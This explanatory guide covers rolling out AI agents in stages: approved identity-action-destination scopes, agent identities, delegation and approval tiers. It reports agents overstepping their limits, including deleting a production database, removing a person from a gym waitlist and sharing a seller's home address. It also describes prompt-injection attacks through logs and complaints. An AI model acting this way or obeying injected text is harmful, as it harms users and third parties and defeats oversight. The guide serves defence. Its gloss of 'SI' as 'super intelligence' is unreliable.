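# Rolling out AI agent actions in stages: approving identities, actions and destinations, and closing visibility gaps before expansion

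## Agent actions, staged release and the approved scope

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and uses tools over several steps to complete a task. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also look up the order, write to the customer and pay the refund. Organisations usually begin with a pilot, in which a few people use the agent for a few tasks, and widen it later. To widen it safely, they need to know what the agent is currently allowed to do, whose account it uses and where it may send its results.

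The term "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as able to plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user sets. Software agents that follow fixed rules are much older than those built on language models. The difficulties below come from the newer kind, because their developers do not write out the steps in advance.

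### How model output changes another system

A language model only produces output such as text, and other software turns that output into actions. The developer gives the model descriptions of the available tools, for example a tool named "refund" that takes an order number and an amount. When the model's output contains a correctly formed call to that tool, the surrounding program passes the call to a connector, which lets an agent read from or act on another application, such as email or a customer database. The connector attaches an account's credentials and sends the request. The receiving application checks what that account may do, carries out or rejects the request, and returns a result. The program adds the result to the text that the model works from, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

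Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for communication between agents and tools. A computer-use agent instead operates a browser or desktop through clicks and keystrokes. IMDA points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same screen, which makes its possible actions much harder to list.

An agent's identity is the account whose credentials it uses. That account's permissions, rather than the model, limit what a call can do. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose *AI-GRACE*, a method for planning agent deployments. They observe that the same model can power a read-only assistant or an agent authorized to change operational records, and conclude that testing the model alone cannot justify either deployment.

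A write action changes something outside the agent: it creates, edits, sends, pays or deletes. When the agent only drafts, a person completes the action. If the agent proposes a reply in a side panel, a support representative can correct it before sending it, and a bad sentence takes a minute to fix. If the agent sends the reply through an email connector, the customer may read the bad sentence before any employee does. The harm then depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which staff can easily move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Actions that create a contract or a sale are harder still to reverse, because other obligations follow from them.

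The boundary between read and write actions can be unclear. Saving a draft in a shared mailbox is a write action because it creates a record there, and another automation may later send it. Read actions also need limits. They leave the source unchanged, but they bring data into the model's working text, and a later write action can send that data elsewhere. The data may also contain instructions planted by an outsider, an attack known as prompt injection.

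In May, PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, lost an entire production database and its backups to an unwanted write action by an AI agent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the agent deleted them after encountering mismatched credentials during a routine task. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. This is the company's own account of its failure, but the mechanism is clear enough. The same model output would not have deleted anything if it had only been shown to an engineer as a suggestion.

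### Staged release before agents

Software teams had ways to limit the damage from a bad change long before language models. Under change approval, an engineer who wants to alter an important system files a written request that describes the change, its timing, what might break and how to reverse it. A manager or review board approves or rejects it. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of users or traffic to a new version and compare its errors with those of the old one. They increase the share if the new version performs well and withdraw the new version if it does not.

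These methods work well when developers have fixed the program's steps beforehand. Someone reviewing a change request can read the changed code or the exact command. In a canary release, engineers can use the first 1% of traffic to learn a good deal about the other 99%, if the two are similar.

A reviewer cannot read an agent's steps in advance because the model composes them at run time. The ASD's ACSC guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly by six national cyber security agencies, warns that apparently identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. A successful pilot run therefore gives less assurance about the next run than it would with conventional software.

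The steps an agent chooses can depart far from its task. In a recent case in Australia, an agent assigned to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. A manager who approved "book a gym class" would have had little reason to think about other people's places on the list. A canary release might also have missed the problem if every class in the pilot had free places.

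The share of users alone is also a poor measure of exposure. An agent that serves 1% of customers but can refund any amount to any card may lose more money than an agent that serves every customer but can only read orders. Staged release for agents therefore has to control permissions as well as audience size. A stage is a period with a fixed approved scope and stated exit conditions. An expansion is any addition to that scope: more users, identities, actions or destinations, higher limits, or less need for human approval.

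Canary release is still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing two versions of a model on the same work while permissions stay fixed. This helps engineers distinguish the effect of the new model from the effect of new permissions.

### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance comes from six agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and CISA announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

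The central advice on rollout from ASD's ACSC and its partners is to deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. They recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and restricting the available actions where necessary. Continuous evaluation should inform decisions to widen the scope or, after failures, to remove access. They put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains. They also suggest asking whether an organisation needs an agent at all, since removing a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

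The guidance is somewhat inconsistent about how far an organisation should eventually extend its use of agents. The introduction advises using them *only* for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while the conclusion speaks of *beginning* with low-risk ones, and other sections describe human approval for high-impact actions. A reasonable reading is that the stricter limit applies until security practices and standards mature. The agencies give no numerical test of low risk, so an organisation must still decide for itself whether a $50 refund qualifies.

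Singapore's framework is more permissive in tone and more detailed about design. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the advice to organisations: choose suitable uses, limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define the checkpoints that require human approval. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

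The newer text distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). An organisation can restrict one without the other. For example, a support agent might have complete freedom to plan an investigation but only read access to orders. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually with continuous monitoring, and suggests controlling the rollout by users, by the tools and protocols available to the agent, and by the systems the agent can reach.

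GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used all three. When it introduced two coding agents in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, without connections to MCP servers and only on systems that held less sensitive data and were not critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a process for connecting to approved MCP servers. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside vendors, and adds approved connections a few at a time. GovTech reports that the first phase exposed network configuration problems and that constant approval requests burdened reviewers. The published account gives no error rates for either phase, so it shows that a large organisation can run a staged release, but not how much harm the staging prevented.

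Neither document is binding. The six agencies describe their material as general and not legal advice, and IMDA presents its framework as considerations and emerging practices. Other duties still apply. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Singapore's Parliament on 7 October that existing regulations and guidelines cover agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

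The six agencies do not appear to have revised their guidance. Later, on 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published a separate document with ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate highly capable agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies deploying agents can apply them too. On 14 October, Singapore's IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, which builds on the framework and does not change its advice on gradual rollout.

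### The approved scope as a set of triples

Limits on an agent's actions are enforceable only when someone writes them in a form that software can check. An approved scope is the written list of combinations of identity, action and destination permitted at a given stage. The destination is the record, recipient, channel, file or outside service that receives the action's output.

Each permitted combination is a triple (*i*, *a*, *d*). If *I* is the set of identities, *A* the set of actions and *D* the set of destinations, then the approved scope *S* is a subset of all possible combinations:

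*S* ⊆ *I* × *A* × *D*

A proposed action may proceed only if its triple belongs to *S*. Everything else is blocked, including combinations that nobody considered when defining *S*. This default matters because a list of prohibitions would have to anticipate every unwanted step, and the gym booking shows how hard that is.

Neither official document prescribes triples. The nearest recommendation, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, is to limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that a task needs. They also call for a distinct identity for each agent and a central policy check on every request. Triples combine these requirements in one record.

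The check has to run outside the model. An instruction in the prompt, such as "only refund the original card", is part of the text the model processes, so a conflicting instruction or a long task can weaken its effect. IMDA prefers access controls at the tool layer, which prevent a forbidden call from running whatever the model produces. Cuneo and colleagues similarly argue that, where feasible, organisations should enforce important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation. They illustrate their design argument with a fictional bank and acknowledge that the method still needs empirical evaluation.

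The check can sit in a gateway between the agent and its connectors. The gateway takes the identity from the authenticated session, never from the model's description of itself. It translates the tool call into an action on the approved list and determines the real destination, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the one on the customer's record. It then checks whether the current scope includes that combination of identity, action and destination. If it does, the gateway passes the call to the connector; otherwise, it blocks the call and records the refusal.

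The gateway must check authorisation for each request. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical support-ticket agent that keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses those stale decisions to reach account-management functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check would stop the attacker from using stale decisions to reach the account-management functions, but only if every request passes through the gateway. If the agent can also run commands on a machine that holds the same credentials, it can reach the application without going through the gateway.

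Fixed triples are poorly suited to complex tasks, which IMDA notes may require permissions that change with context and risk. They also work badly for computer-use agents, because a gateway that receives only a mouse click may not be able to distinguish a click that opens an order from one that cancels it. For such agents, the organisation has to rely more on account permissions and on controls inside the receiving application. Triples work best where tools have narrow, named functions and the work repeats, as in much of customer support.

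### A customer support agent

Consider a retailer that wants an agent to help its support representatives. The agent can use two identities: the account of the representative handling the case, and a service account, which belongs to an automated process and to no individual employee. (Letting several people or agents share an account creates problems of its own.) The agent has four actions and four destinations. The retailer wants only these combinations:

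| Identity | Action | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Representative's account | Read an order | Support console |
| Representative's account | Send a reply | Customer's verified address |
| Service account | Refund up to $50 | Original card |
| Service account | Post a weekly summary | Internal support channel |

Suppose the retailer instead approves identities, actions and destinations in three separate lists. Every entry is necessary for the work, and a reviewer could read each list and find nothing objectionable. But together the lists permit 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, and the retailer wants only four of them.

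Of the other 28 combinations, 24 have the wrong destination, because each of the four actions has three wrong destinations and either identity could perform it (4 × 3 × 2 = 24). The remaining four have the right destination but the wrong identity. Some of the 28 are meaningless, such as a payment system refunding money to a chat channel, but others would work.

| Identity | Action | Destination | What the combination would permit |
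|---|---|---|---|
| Representative's account | Read an order | Internal support channel | The customer's name, address and purchases appear before everyone in the channel |
| Service account | Read an order | Customer's verified address | The customer receives the full internal record, including any staff notes about suspected fraud |
| Representative's account | Post a weekly summary | Customer's verified address | One customer receives a summary of other customers' complaints |
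| Service account | Refund up to $50 | Customer's verified address | If the payment tool can issue store credit by email, money leaves by a route that nobody approved |
| Representative's account | Refund up to $50 | Original card | The payment log attributes the agent's refund to an employee |
| Service account | Send a reply | Customer's verified address | The agent can write to customers outside the representative's own cases, with no representative's name on the message |

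As the pilot expands, separate lists allow more combinations that fall outside the intended scope. Suppose the retailer adds a courier's help desk so that the agent can ask about missing parcels from the representative's account. This requires only one new triple, but separate lists would let both identities use all four actions with the new destination, adding eight combinations for a total of 40. The service account could then send order records or internal summaries to an outside company.

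A retailer can get part of the benefit with simpler controls by giving each identity its own lists of actions and destinations. The representative's account and the service account then each have two actions and two destinations, which leaves (2 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 8 combinations instead of 32. Four are still unwanted, and at least one could cause harm because it lets the representative's account send a raw order record to the customer. Careful tool design can remove that combination too, in the same way that a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount can refund only the card already on the order. The triple is still useful because it defines what the tool should enforce, and a tester can try the forbidden combinations one by one.

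The $50 limit is part of the action's definition, so a $51 refund is outside the scope. Two $50 refunds on the same order would still be allowed unless the definition also counts earlier refunds. Approving a combination of identity, action and destination also does not settle whether a person must confirm each payment; approval tiers cover that. Under the stricter wording of the six-agency guidance, a cautious retailer might leave the refund out of its first stage and start with the order lookup, after checking how much personal data the order contains.

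An exact scope does not ensure that the content of a permitted action is correct. A reply that promises the wrong delivery date to the correct customer can still match the approved identity, action and destination. The Straits Times describes a more serious case, in which Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up without the seller's knowledge. A marketplace agent may well need permission to message buyers, so preventing that message would have required a control on its content or a person to review it before it was sent.

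### What else the record holds

The list of triples needs a version number, the name of the person who approved it, a start date and an end date. For the retailer, the head of customer support might approve version 1 to run from 2 to 27 November 2026.

The version lets an investigator apply the rules that were in force at the time of an event. If the retailer raises the refund limit to $100 in December, an $80 refund made in November was still outside the scope. Overwriting the old list would hide that. The approver's name identifies who accepted the risk and who can answer questions about an ambiguous entry. A department's name would be less useful, because people in it may each assume that someone else made the decision.

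An end date makes permission lapse unless someone renews it. To illustrate the danger of permanent access, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs, and an attacker later uses its excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Expiry forces another review, but it also creates work and can interrupt the service if nobody renews the permission on time. The retailer can prepare for an interruption by having representatives take over refunds and replies when the agent's scope expires.

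Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, grants its payroll agent authority for one pay cycle at a time. According to IMDA's case study, the company's human resources director issues the agent a new digital credential before each monthly cycle. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and expense limits, and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against those terms, blocks anything outside them and logs the attempt. The case study reports no independent test of the design. The design does show that an organisation can build a time limit into the authority itself, so that it expires even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

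The record should also identify the model and connector versions in use. IMDA treats model updates and tool modifications as reasons to consider a change review. A new model may not add any combinations of identity, action and destination to the approved list, but it may take the permitted actions more often, in a different order or on different cases. A connector update can change the actions themselves. For example, if a new release of the payment tool adds a store-credit option to the "refund" command, the command changes even though the wording of the approved scope does not.

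## Approving identities: whose authority the agent uses

Every entry in the support agent's approved scope names an identity. An agent can act through the account of the person who asked, through an account shared by several people or programs, or under its own identity.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Name in the receiving system's log | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in user's account | The user's | The user's, sometimes with the name of the connected app | Disconnect or disable that user's account |
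| Shared or service account | The shared account's, whoever asks | The shared account's | Disable the account, which stops everything that uses it |
| Agent's own identity | The agent's, ideally narrowed by those of the person it acts for | The agent's, with a link to that person | Disable that one agent |

### The signed-in user's account

Suppose a representative asks the agent to find a missing parcel. The first time she uses the order connector, the order system shows her a prompt to allow or refuse the agent acting on her behalf. If she agrees, the system issues a token, which the connector sends with later requests in place of her password. This exchange usually follows the OAuth 2.0 standard. The order system then checks her permissions as if she had opened the order herself.

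Claude, Anthropic's AI model and assistant, works this way by default. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, Claude inherits a member's permissions from the connected service, so it can't open a record that the member can't open. The organisation doesn't need to design separate permissions for Claude, but the existing ones may be too broad. A representative may have access to every order because any customer could call her, but she opens perhaps sixty a day, while an agent with the same access could open thousands.

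Her name also appears in the order system's log. Unless the system records which app sent the request, an investigator cannot tell whether she or the agent changed a delivery address.

The employee can end the access by disconnecting her account. An administrator can also remove the connector from her role, or the IT department can disable her account in the identity provider, the central service employees use to log in. Anthropic also offers a version that lets administrators grant connector access to whole groups through the identity provider, so members don't have to link their accounts one by one. This version works only with connectors whose providers support it.

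Employees sometimes skip the token and give the agent their password, or run it on a laptop under their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns against both because the agent can then impersonate the employee with broad access, and the organisation can no longer prove who performed an action (non-repudiation). An agent can also ask for a password partway through a task, using an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user, although the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information. An employee who provides the password gives the agent an identity that nobody approved.

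### A shared or service account

Now suppose the representative asks for a refund and the agent uses a service account. The connector sends that account's credentials, and the payment system checks the account's limit and records its name. The payment system receives no information about the representative unless the connector adds it. A trainee with no authority to pay refunds would get the same result.

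A service account suits work that starts when nobody is present, such as a weekly summary, and it can have much narrower permissions than any employee. Disabling the account stops the agent for everyone at once, which helps in an emergency. To exclude one person, an administrator has to remove them from the agent's list of users. If the account also runs another job, such as the nightly stock export, staff may hesitate to disable it when they should.

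Service accounts often use a fixed key that stays valid for months. As NIST points out, such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or log can make the same calls. A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. Another technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the legitimate sender, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

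### An identity of the agent's own

NIST prefers to give each agent a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind them to the person or system operating it. In the refund example, the connector would present a credential for "support agent, acting for this representative". The payment system could check both parties and record both names, and an administrator could disable the agent without affecting the representative's account or any other program.

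A service account that only one agent uses identifies the agent but not the requester. Some receiving systems, such as older payment systems, may have room for only one account name. The organisation then has to keep the second name elsewhere, for example in the gateway's record.

### OpenAI's two connection types

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that employees build for repeated tasks and share with colleagues. For each app the agent uses, the builder chooses between two kinds of connection. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the app as themselves. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared connection and nobody signs in during the run.

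The term "agent-owned connection" is misleading, because the connection may run on the builder's personal account. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account when possible and to limit its access to what the agent needs.

An agent that works in Slack, the workplace messaging service, must use shared connections for all its apps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. A team that moves a working agent from ChatGPT to Slack may therefore have to change the agent's identity, even if its instructions and tools stay the same. For the retailer, every order lookup that used to run with the representative's permissions would now run with those of the shared account, an expansion that needs approval like any other.

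It also makes channel membership a form of access control. Anyone in the channel can call the agent, and the builder can set it to respond to every message. OpenAI recommends that builders who connect a personal account use a trusted channel containing only company employees. Even there, a colleague who joins to follow the discussion gains whatever access the connection allows.

Publishing an agent with a personal connection creates the same problem outside Slack. For example, a team leader who can refund up to $500 might build an agent with her own payment connection and publish it to the company directory. When a trainee asks the agent for a $400 refund, the payment system receives the team leader's credentials, applies her limit and records her as the payer, even if she is on holiday. If her limit later rises, so does the limit for everyone who uses the agent, although nobody has edited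 it. By default, OpenAI's agents ask for approval before write actions, but that approval does not change whose permissions the connection uses.

Administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with personal or shared connections, but OpenAI describes a single permission that covers both. A retailer that grants it so that agents can use a service account cannot also use it to block personal accounts. Someone has to inspect each agent's connections, and can do so through OpenAI's interface for compliance teams, which shows every agent's full configuration.

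### When the product cannot express the pilot

Even when the organisation has a suitable identity for the agent, it has to restrict that identity's use to the intended people. A product's settings can prevent that restriction, as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows. For example, the retailer might want ten support representatives to use Cowork with the order system, while a finance team tries Cowork without it.

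According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* in April 2026, administrators could grant Cowork to particular groups, but enabling a connector made it available to everyone in the organisation. Each employee still had to link an account, so a person with no login for the order system gained no access to it. But a finance employee with a login for checking invoices could have connected it, regardless of the written scope. To prevent this, the retailer could have withheld the connector or set up separate organisations, a choice that the guide describes as difficult to change later.

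That restriction no longer applies on Enterprise plans. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* described permissions that administrators can set by role for each connector and each tool within it. The three levels are "Blocked", "Needs approval" and "Always allow".

The guide's other rule still holds. Someone who belongs to several groups gets the union of their permissions, and no role can remove what another grants. For connectors, the most permissive role counts, up to a limit that the organisation sets for everyone. If the three levels have the values 0, 1 and 2, *p* is the organisation's limit and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the levels in the member's roles, then:

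highest level available = min(*p*, max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ))

Suppose the pilot role sets the refund tool to "Needs approval", but an older role for all staff and the organisation both set it to "Always allow". The result is min(2, max(1, 2)) = 2, or "Always allow", so the pilot's restriction has no effect. Adding a stricter role would not help. The administrator has to change the older role or lower the limit for the whole organisation. Within Cowork, a separate setting, off by default, still makes members approve write tools for each task.

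According to OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), ChatGPT's roles also combine permissions as a union, and a rule that allows something overrides one that denies it.

Anthropic's connector permissions apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom". Members with the standard User role see every connector that the organisation has enabled. A pilot can therefore lose its restrictions by accident if the company starts assigning roles from its staff directory. At the next full synchronisation, a "Custom" member can revert to a standard role unless the directory maps that person's group to "Custom". A role that grants "all capabilities" also gains new features as Anthropic releases them, so access widens without a decision by the retailer.

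Administrators can check the outcome with "View effective role", which lists what a member can use and which role grants it. An approver should check this for several real pilot members, including someone who belongs to two groups. These controls don't cover connectors that employees run on their own computers.

### Delegation from one agent to another

Identity is harder to track when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the support agent asks a separate billing agent to issue the refund. The representative may approve up to $50, the support agent may request up to $100, and the billing agent may pay up to $500. If the request identifies only the support agent, the billing agent can pay $100, and the representative obtains twice her limit.

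Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The usual remedy is attenuation, where each handoff may pass on the same authority or less. Here the limit would be $50, the lowest of the three limits ($50, $100 and $500). The payment system can apply it only if both handoffs preserve the representative's identity or a limit derived from it.

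As with the gateway's check, a name in the agents' own messages is not enough, so the identity system has to issue a token that the agents cannot alter. The token should identify the original requester, the agent now acting and the agents that acted before it. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry this information along a chain of people and agents.

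Sometimes an organisation deliberately lets an agent do what the requester cannot. For example, the retailer's service account might pay routine refunds for representatives who have no access to the payment system. The retailer still needs to record who made each request, so that someone can cancel a representative's tasks if she leaves the company and an investigator can ask her what she requested if a refund looks wrong.

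The chain can also break before the first agent starts. According to OpenAI's help page, other software can start a workspace agent through an API, but the API returns no run identifier. A help-desk program could therefore record that it sent a request on behalf of a particular representative, but not which run resulted. It could include a case number in the request, but that number would pass through the model as ordinary text.

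Some tasks have more than one requester. A weekly summary may draw on cases from twenty representatives, none of whom is allowed to see all the others' cases. Attenuating the agent's access to what all of them are allowed to see would leave almost nothing to report, while a broad service account could reveal restricted cases to everyone in the channel. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how an organisation should determine whether users may see information that an agent has combined, but leaves the question open.

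### NIST's work on agent identity

That February concept paper began a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with commercial products. The NCCoE asked companies and researchers how to handle "on behalf of" requests, revoke an agent's credentials and bind an agent to the human who authorises it. It also asked how to define least privilege (no more access than the task requires) when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions. The initial project covers agents inside enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the retailer decide how to treat a customer's own shopping agent.

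NIST followed the August post with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. More than 600 responses to the concept paper informed the principles.

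NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans a practice guide with example systems from its laboratory. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.) The principles are therefore informed advice, and NIST has not yet demonstrated a complete system that follows them. An organisation starting a pilot now can use short-lived tokens and separate accounts, but it should expect to fill some gaps itself, particularly in handoffs between agents.

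### Checks before admitting an identity

An approver can turn this advice into five checks. The first is a human owner. A commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech argues that someone must sign off on what each agent can do and which systems it can touch. The other checks are least privilege, an expiry date, a successful test of revocation, and log entries that distinguish the agent from everyone else. For the retailer's two identities, the approver would look for the following:

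| Check | Representative's account | Service account |
|---|---|---|
| Human owner | The representative owns the account; the head of customer support answers for the agent's use of it | A named payments manager, with a deputy |
| Least privilege | The agent's token allows order lookups and replies, even if the representative can do more | Refunds up to $50 to the original card, and posts in one channel |
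| Expiry | The agent's access ends on 27 November with version 1 of the scope, while her own login continues | The credential ends on the same date |
| Tested revocation | After disconnection, the agent's next lookup fails and she can still work | After disabling, a waiting refund fails and no other process stops |
| Distinguishable log entries | The order and email systems show which requests came through the agent | No other program uses the account, and each refund carries the requester's name |

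The approver should watch the revocation test, because changes to permissions may not take effect immediately. Anthropic warns that role changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Some applications accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has withdrawn the underlying permission. In a test copy of the payment system, the retailer can start a series of small refunds, disable the service account halfway through and count how many still succeed. If refunds continue for ten minutes, staff need a faster way to stop them, such as blocking the account in the payment system.

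To check the logs, a representative can look up one order by hand and another through the agent, then send one reply each way. A colleague who did not watch then tries to identify the agent's entries. If the order system marks them but the email system does not, the retailer can let the agent use the representative's account for lookups and have her send the replies herself until the email system marks them too.

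## Approving actions: what the agent may change

Once an identity has passed those checks, the approver has to decide which actions it may take. Software vendors and managers often describe access in broad terms, such as "manage customer records". In the retailer's customer database, that phrase could cover correcting a phone number, merging two accounts or deleting ten thousand accounts.

### Breaking up a broad permission

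The approver can start with the list of functions that the connector exposes, which may be long. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, a help page for the company's Work agent, gives the example of a connector with dozens of functions and explains that users can set approval for each one. Even a single function can be too broad. A function called "update record" might change a phone number or a credit limit, so the approver should treat each field that matters as a separate action.

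For the retailer, "manage customer records" might break down like this:

| Action | Effect | Can staff reverse it? | Value at stake | Records per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one customer | Personal data enters the model's working text | Not if the data goes further | None directly | 1 |
| Add an internal note | Staff and other agents may rely on the note | Yes | None directly | 1 |
| Change a phone number | Calls and security codes go to a new number | Yes, if the database keeps the old one | Possibly the whole account | 1 |
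| Change a delivery address | Open orders go elsewhere | Until the courier collects the parcel | The goods in those orders | 1, plus open orders |
| Merge two accounts | Two order histories become one | Often only by hand | Any store credit | 2 |
| Export the customer list | A copy exists outside the database | No, once someone has downloaded it | Hard to estimate | All |
| Delete an account | The history disappears | Only from a backup | Any store credit | 1 |

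Effect needs its own column because an edit that looks trivial can have serious consequences. If customers reset their passwords by text message, whoever controls the new phone number can take over the account, even though changing the number looks like the most trivial edit in the table.

Reversibility is often a matter of degree. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. Compensating for an action means taking a second action that cancels its effect, such as restoring the old phone number. Nobody can unsend an email, and a retailer that refunds the wrong customer has to ask for the money back. Tallam would require explicit authorisation for every non-compensable action. The retailer can check how it has classified its actions by making each change in a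 test copy of the database and then trying to undo it.

The last column understates the risk when an agent repeats a call. Tallam describes a user who asks an agent to clean up next week's calendar. The agent is allowed to cancel any single meeting, but it cancels so many that the week no longer resembles what she wanted. Tallam proposes counting the changes in the whole plan and asking a person when they exceed a threshold. The retailer could likewise let the agent correct one phone number per case and send any request for twenty corrections to a supervisor.

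### Why reading needs approval too

Connectors often let an agent read far more than its task needs. In another of Tallam's examples, a user wants a summary of one email thread, but the mail connector opens the entire mailbox. Tallam would restrict the search to that thread before any text reaches the agent, because the model would already have processed anything removed later. For the retailer, "look up the order in this case" is therefore a better action than "search orders".

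Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) considers agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In its example, an attacker who controls one program on the system makes it write a log entry that contains an instruction to shut down the checkout service. If an agent with broad permissions reads the entry and its model follows the instruction, the agent causes an outage. A customer could put a similar instruction in a complaint to the retailer.

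Podala Narasimha repeats a rule of thumb from Meta and the programmer Simon Willison that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage. A support agent can't easily work without any of them, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and writes back. Podala Narasimha accepts the combination only with human approval, so a person should approve the agent's replies at the retailer.

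### Two schemes of approval tiers

Once the actions are separate, each can have its own level of oversight. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, uses three tiers based on impact and reversibility:

- **Autonomous:** the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions without asking.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator learns of them.
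- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval.

AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. It also warns against applying the same oversight to every action, because that either delays routine work or lets serious actions through unchecked. If nobody answers an approval request in time, it should go to a second reviewer or end in a safe default, such as not paying a refund.

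In the retailer's case, the agent could add notes autonomously, and correcting a shop's opening hours in a customer note hardly needs more oversight. Changing a delivery address could be a notify action only if the operator has time to reverse it before the courier arrives. Replies are harder to place because even a routine delivery confirmation, which carries little risk, is irreversible. A literal reading of the AWS rule therefore puts every email in the approve tier, which is sensible for a first stage but probably too slow for a large service later.

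Podala Narasimha's scheme also accounts for where the action happens. Developers build software in a development environment, test its release in staging and run it for real users in production.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (prepare a change or trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies the change |
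| Act (change something directly) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The rule in the bottom-right cell goes further than AWS does. In production, the agent cannot delete anything, even with a reviewer's approval. This protects against a reviewer who is tired after many requests and approves a deletion they shouldn't. Kubernetes rejects the deletion, so the rule should hold even if the gateway is misconfigured.

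The "propose" row is the most useful for the retailer. Podala Narasimha suggests that every tool that acts directly should also have a version that only proposes the action. For example, a "prepare refund" tool could put a completed refund form in the payments team's queue without being able to pay. A support pilot can't use the development column, though, because an agent that handles real customers is working in production, even if the company calls it a test.

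Neither source measures how much harm its tiers prevent. AWS offers guidance without results, and Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates or costs, leaving the experiments to later work. The paper's sample code also doesn't match its table. The gateway rule allows service restarts only in areas whose names begin with "prod-", and the gateway refuses any call that no rule allows, so a restart in development would fail even though the table marks it as automatic. This error blocks a permitted action, but it is just as easy to allow a restricted one by mistake, so a tester should try at least one action for every cell in the table.

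### Defaults in current products

Administrators rarely have to decide from scratch which actions need approval, because the product already has default settings. In OpenAI's workspace agents, write actions default to "Always ask". Depending on the app, the agent's builder can change the default to "Never ask" or choose a custom setting for particular actions.

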